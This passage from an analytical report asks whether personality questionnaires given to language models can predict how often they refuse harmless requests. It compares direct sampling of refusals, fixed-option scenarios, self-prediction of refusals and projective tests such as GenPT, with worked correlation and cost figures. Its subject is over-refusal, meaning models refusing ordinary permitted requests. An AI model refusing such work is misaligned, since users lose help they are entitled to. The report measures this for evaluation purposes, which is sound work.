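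The table can answer this question only if the second method measures behaviour. Serapio-García and colleagues built a table of this kind from two Big Five questionnaires, and required matching traits to correlate at least 0.40 higher, on average, than mismatched ones. Meeting this requirement shows that the two questionnaires agree, but a model could meet it just by describing itself consistently. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes such tables for evaluating language models more generally, with direct questions, paraphrases and translations as the methods. These are useful for checking the effect of wording, but all three still involve questioning the model rather than observing its behaviour.

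### Cheaper or better alternatives

The organisation could skip the questionnaire and count refusals in a small sample of requests. If n is the number of requests, this count correlates with a model's long-run refusal rate at

√(V / (V + N / n)),

where V is the variance of refusal rates between models and N is the average of p × (1 − p), with p as each model's refusal rate. If models refuse 10 per cent of harmless requests on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, V is 0.0025 and N is 0.0875. Seven requests would then give a correlation of about 0.41, 12 would give 0.51 and 34 would give 0.70. A questionnaire that just reached the threshold of 0.40 would therefore be worth no more than seven replies.

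A questionnaire wouldn't be much cheaper than sampling the behaviour directly. Asking 40 items 30 times each requires 1,200 answers, although each answer is a single digit, and models that expose their probabilities need only 40. Questionnaires compare better when the behaviour is rare. If models did something once in 10,000 requests on average, with a standard deviation across models equal to that rate, direct sampling would take about 1,900 requests per model to match a questionnaire that correlated 0.40 with the behaviour. Questionnaires could also save money when each observation is a long task that only an expert can judge.

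| Method | Work for each model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled requests | Full replies, plus a classifier checked against people | Measures the behaviour itself, if the requests resemble real use |
| Scenarios with fixed options | One choice per scenario, no judge | 0.56 with realistic behaviour in Einwiller and colleagues, interval −0.05 to 0.86 |
| Open-response questionnaire | Written answers, plus judges | 0.65 in the same study, also with a wide interval |
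| A prediction for each request | One short answer per request | 80 to 96 per cent correct in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, but only four models |
| Projective tasks | Written responses, interpretation and diagnosis | Tested against persona descriptions, not refusals |

Scenarios with fixed options are promising but must be written carefully. Einwiller and colleagues turned 12 questionnaire statements into 120 scenarios with five possible actions each, and checked by hand that the options matched the statements. Open responses need accurate judges, and the three judges in Einwiller and colleagues' study together recognised only 38 per cent of authoritarian responses.

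Some models can accurately predict whether they will refuse a particular request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 95.7 per cent of the time, but many of the requests were plainly safe or plainly harmful, which made them easy to predict. Llama 3.1 405B was right about only 68.7 per cent of the requests it nearly always answered. Most of its errors were predictions of refusals that did not happen, so its predictions would make it look much less helpful than it is.

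### Projective tasks

Projective tests use ambiguous material to hide what they measure. *AI Through the Human Lens* (2025) used a picture-story test on language models. Wang and colleagues presented GenPT, which combines three projective tests, at the ACL conference in 2026. In each session, a model with a persona tells stories about eight pictures, describes ten inkblots and completes 20 sentences. A second language model scores the responses, for example on how a story portrays relationships, and uses the scores to estimate the persona's personality or its risk of depression and suicide.

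Wang and colleagues compared these estimates with each persona's known traits, using 15 personas for personality and another 15 for mental health. They repeated the analysis with three small interpreting models, listed in the last column in the order Qwen3, Phi-4-mini and Intern-S1-mini.

| Outcome | Questionnaire | GenPT |
|---|---|---|
| Big Five level correct (of 5 levels) | 37% | 33%, 24%, 29% |
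| Errors in Myers-Briggs type (of 4 letters) | 0.7 | 1.2, 2.2, 1.7 |
| Depression level correct (of 4 levels) | 13% | 20%, 40%, 40% |
| Suicide-risk level correct (of 4 levels) | 20% | 40%, 27%, 7% |

The ordinary questionnaires, whose items resemble the persona descriptions, did better than the projective tests on both measures of personality, whichever model interpreted the projective responses. On Myers-Briggs types, Phi-4-mini made more errors than the 2.0 expected from random guessing.

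GenPT did better than the questionnaires on depression with all three interpreters, and on suicide risk with two. But there were only 15 personas, so 13 per cent is two correct answers and 40 per cent is six. Random guessing among four levels would be right 25 per cent of the time, so the questionnaires were no better than chance on either risk, and neither were some of the GenPT results.

The suicide questionnaire was most biased towards desirable answers when the prompt described a confidential counselling session and asked for honest answers. Under that prompt, 88 per cent of the answers that changed moved towards lower risk. GenPT avoided this bias, but its estimates of depression and suicide risk under the new prompts agreed with its earlier estimates no better than chance, with agreement scores from −0.42 to 0.05. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the small sample. Until a larger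 study shows better agreement, the lack of bias is a weak advantage, because such inconsistent estimates cannot predict much.

GenPT's greater sensitivity to a long counselling conversation also depended on the interpreter. Its depression estimate changed by 0.80 levels with Qwen3 but by only 0.07 and 0.00 with the other two interpreters, no more than the questionnaire's 0.08. Larger interpreters might do better but would need more computing. Wang and colleagues present GenPT as a complement to questionnaires, which is a fair reading of their results. Nobody has yet compared its estimates with refusals, so it offers no evidence on the hospitals' problem.

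### When to use the questionnaire as a screen

The organisation would have good grounds to use the questionnaire for screening if caution scores correlated with refusals at about 0.6 or more across the 60 models, and less strongly with verbosity. The scores would also have to improve predictions for developers and newer models left out of the data used for fitting.

Even then, it would be safer to use the scores to drop the most cautious models than to pick the least cautious. With a correlation of 0.70, keeping only the lowest-scoring third loses 34 per cent of the least-refusing models, whereas dropping the highest-scoring third loses about 7 per cent. The organisation could then sample refusals from the remaining models before its clinicians choose which to examine. It would need to repeat the validation as developers change their training.

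An observed correlation of 0.40 would not be enough to justify excluding a model. With 60 independent models, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.16 to 0.59, so the scores would contain some information about refusals, but perhaps too little for that decision. If a high correlation disappears when one developer's models are removed, it reflects something particular to that developer. If it appears with the classifier's labels but not with human ratings, it may reflect a bias that the classifier and the models share. If only the disguised items predict refusals, the researchers should test them again on new models before anyone relies on them.

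A questionnaire that met every condition would still have to save enough work to justify its use. For common refusals, a correlation of 0.70 saves the organisation about 34 requests per model, which it could send and classify in minutes.
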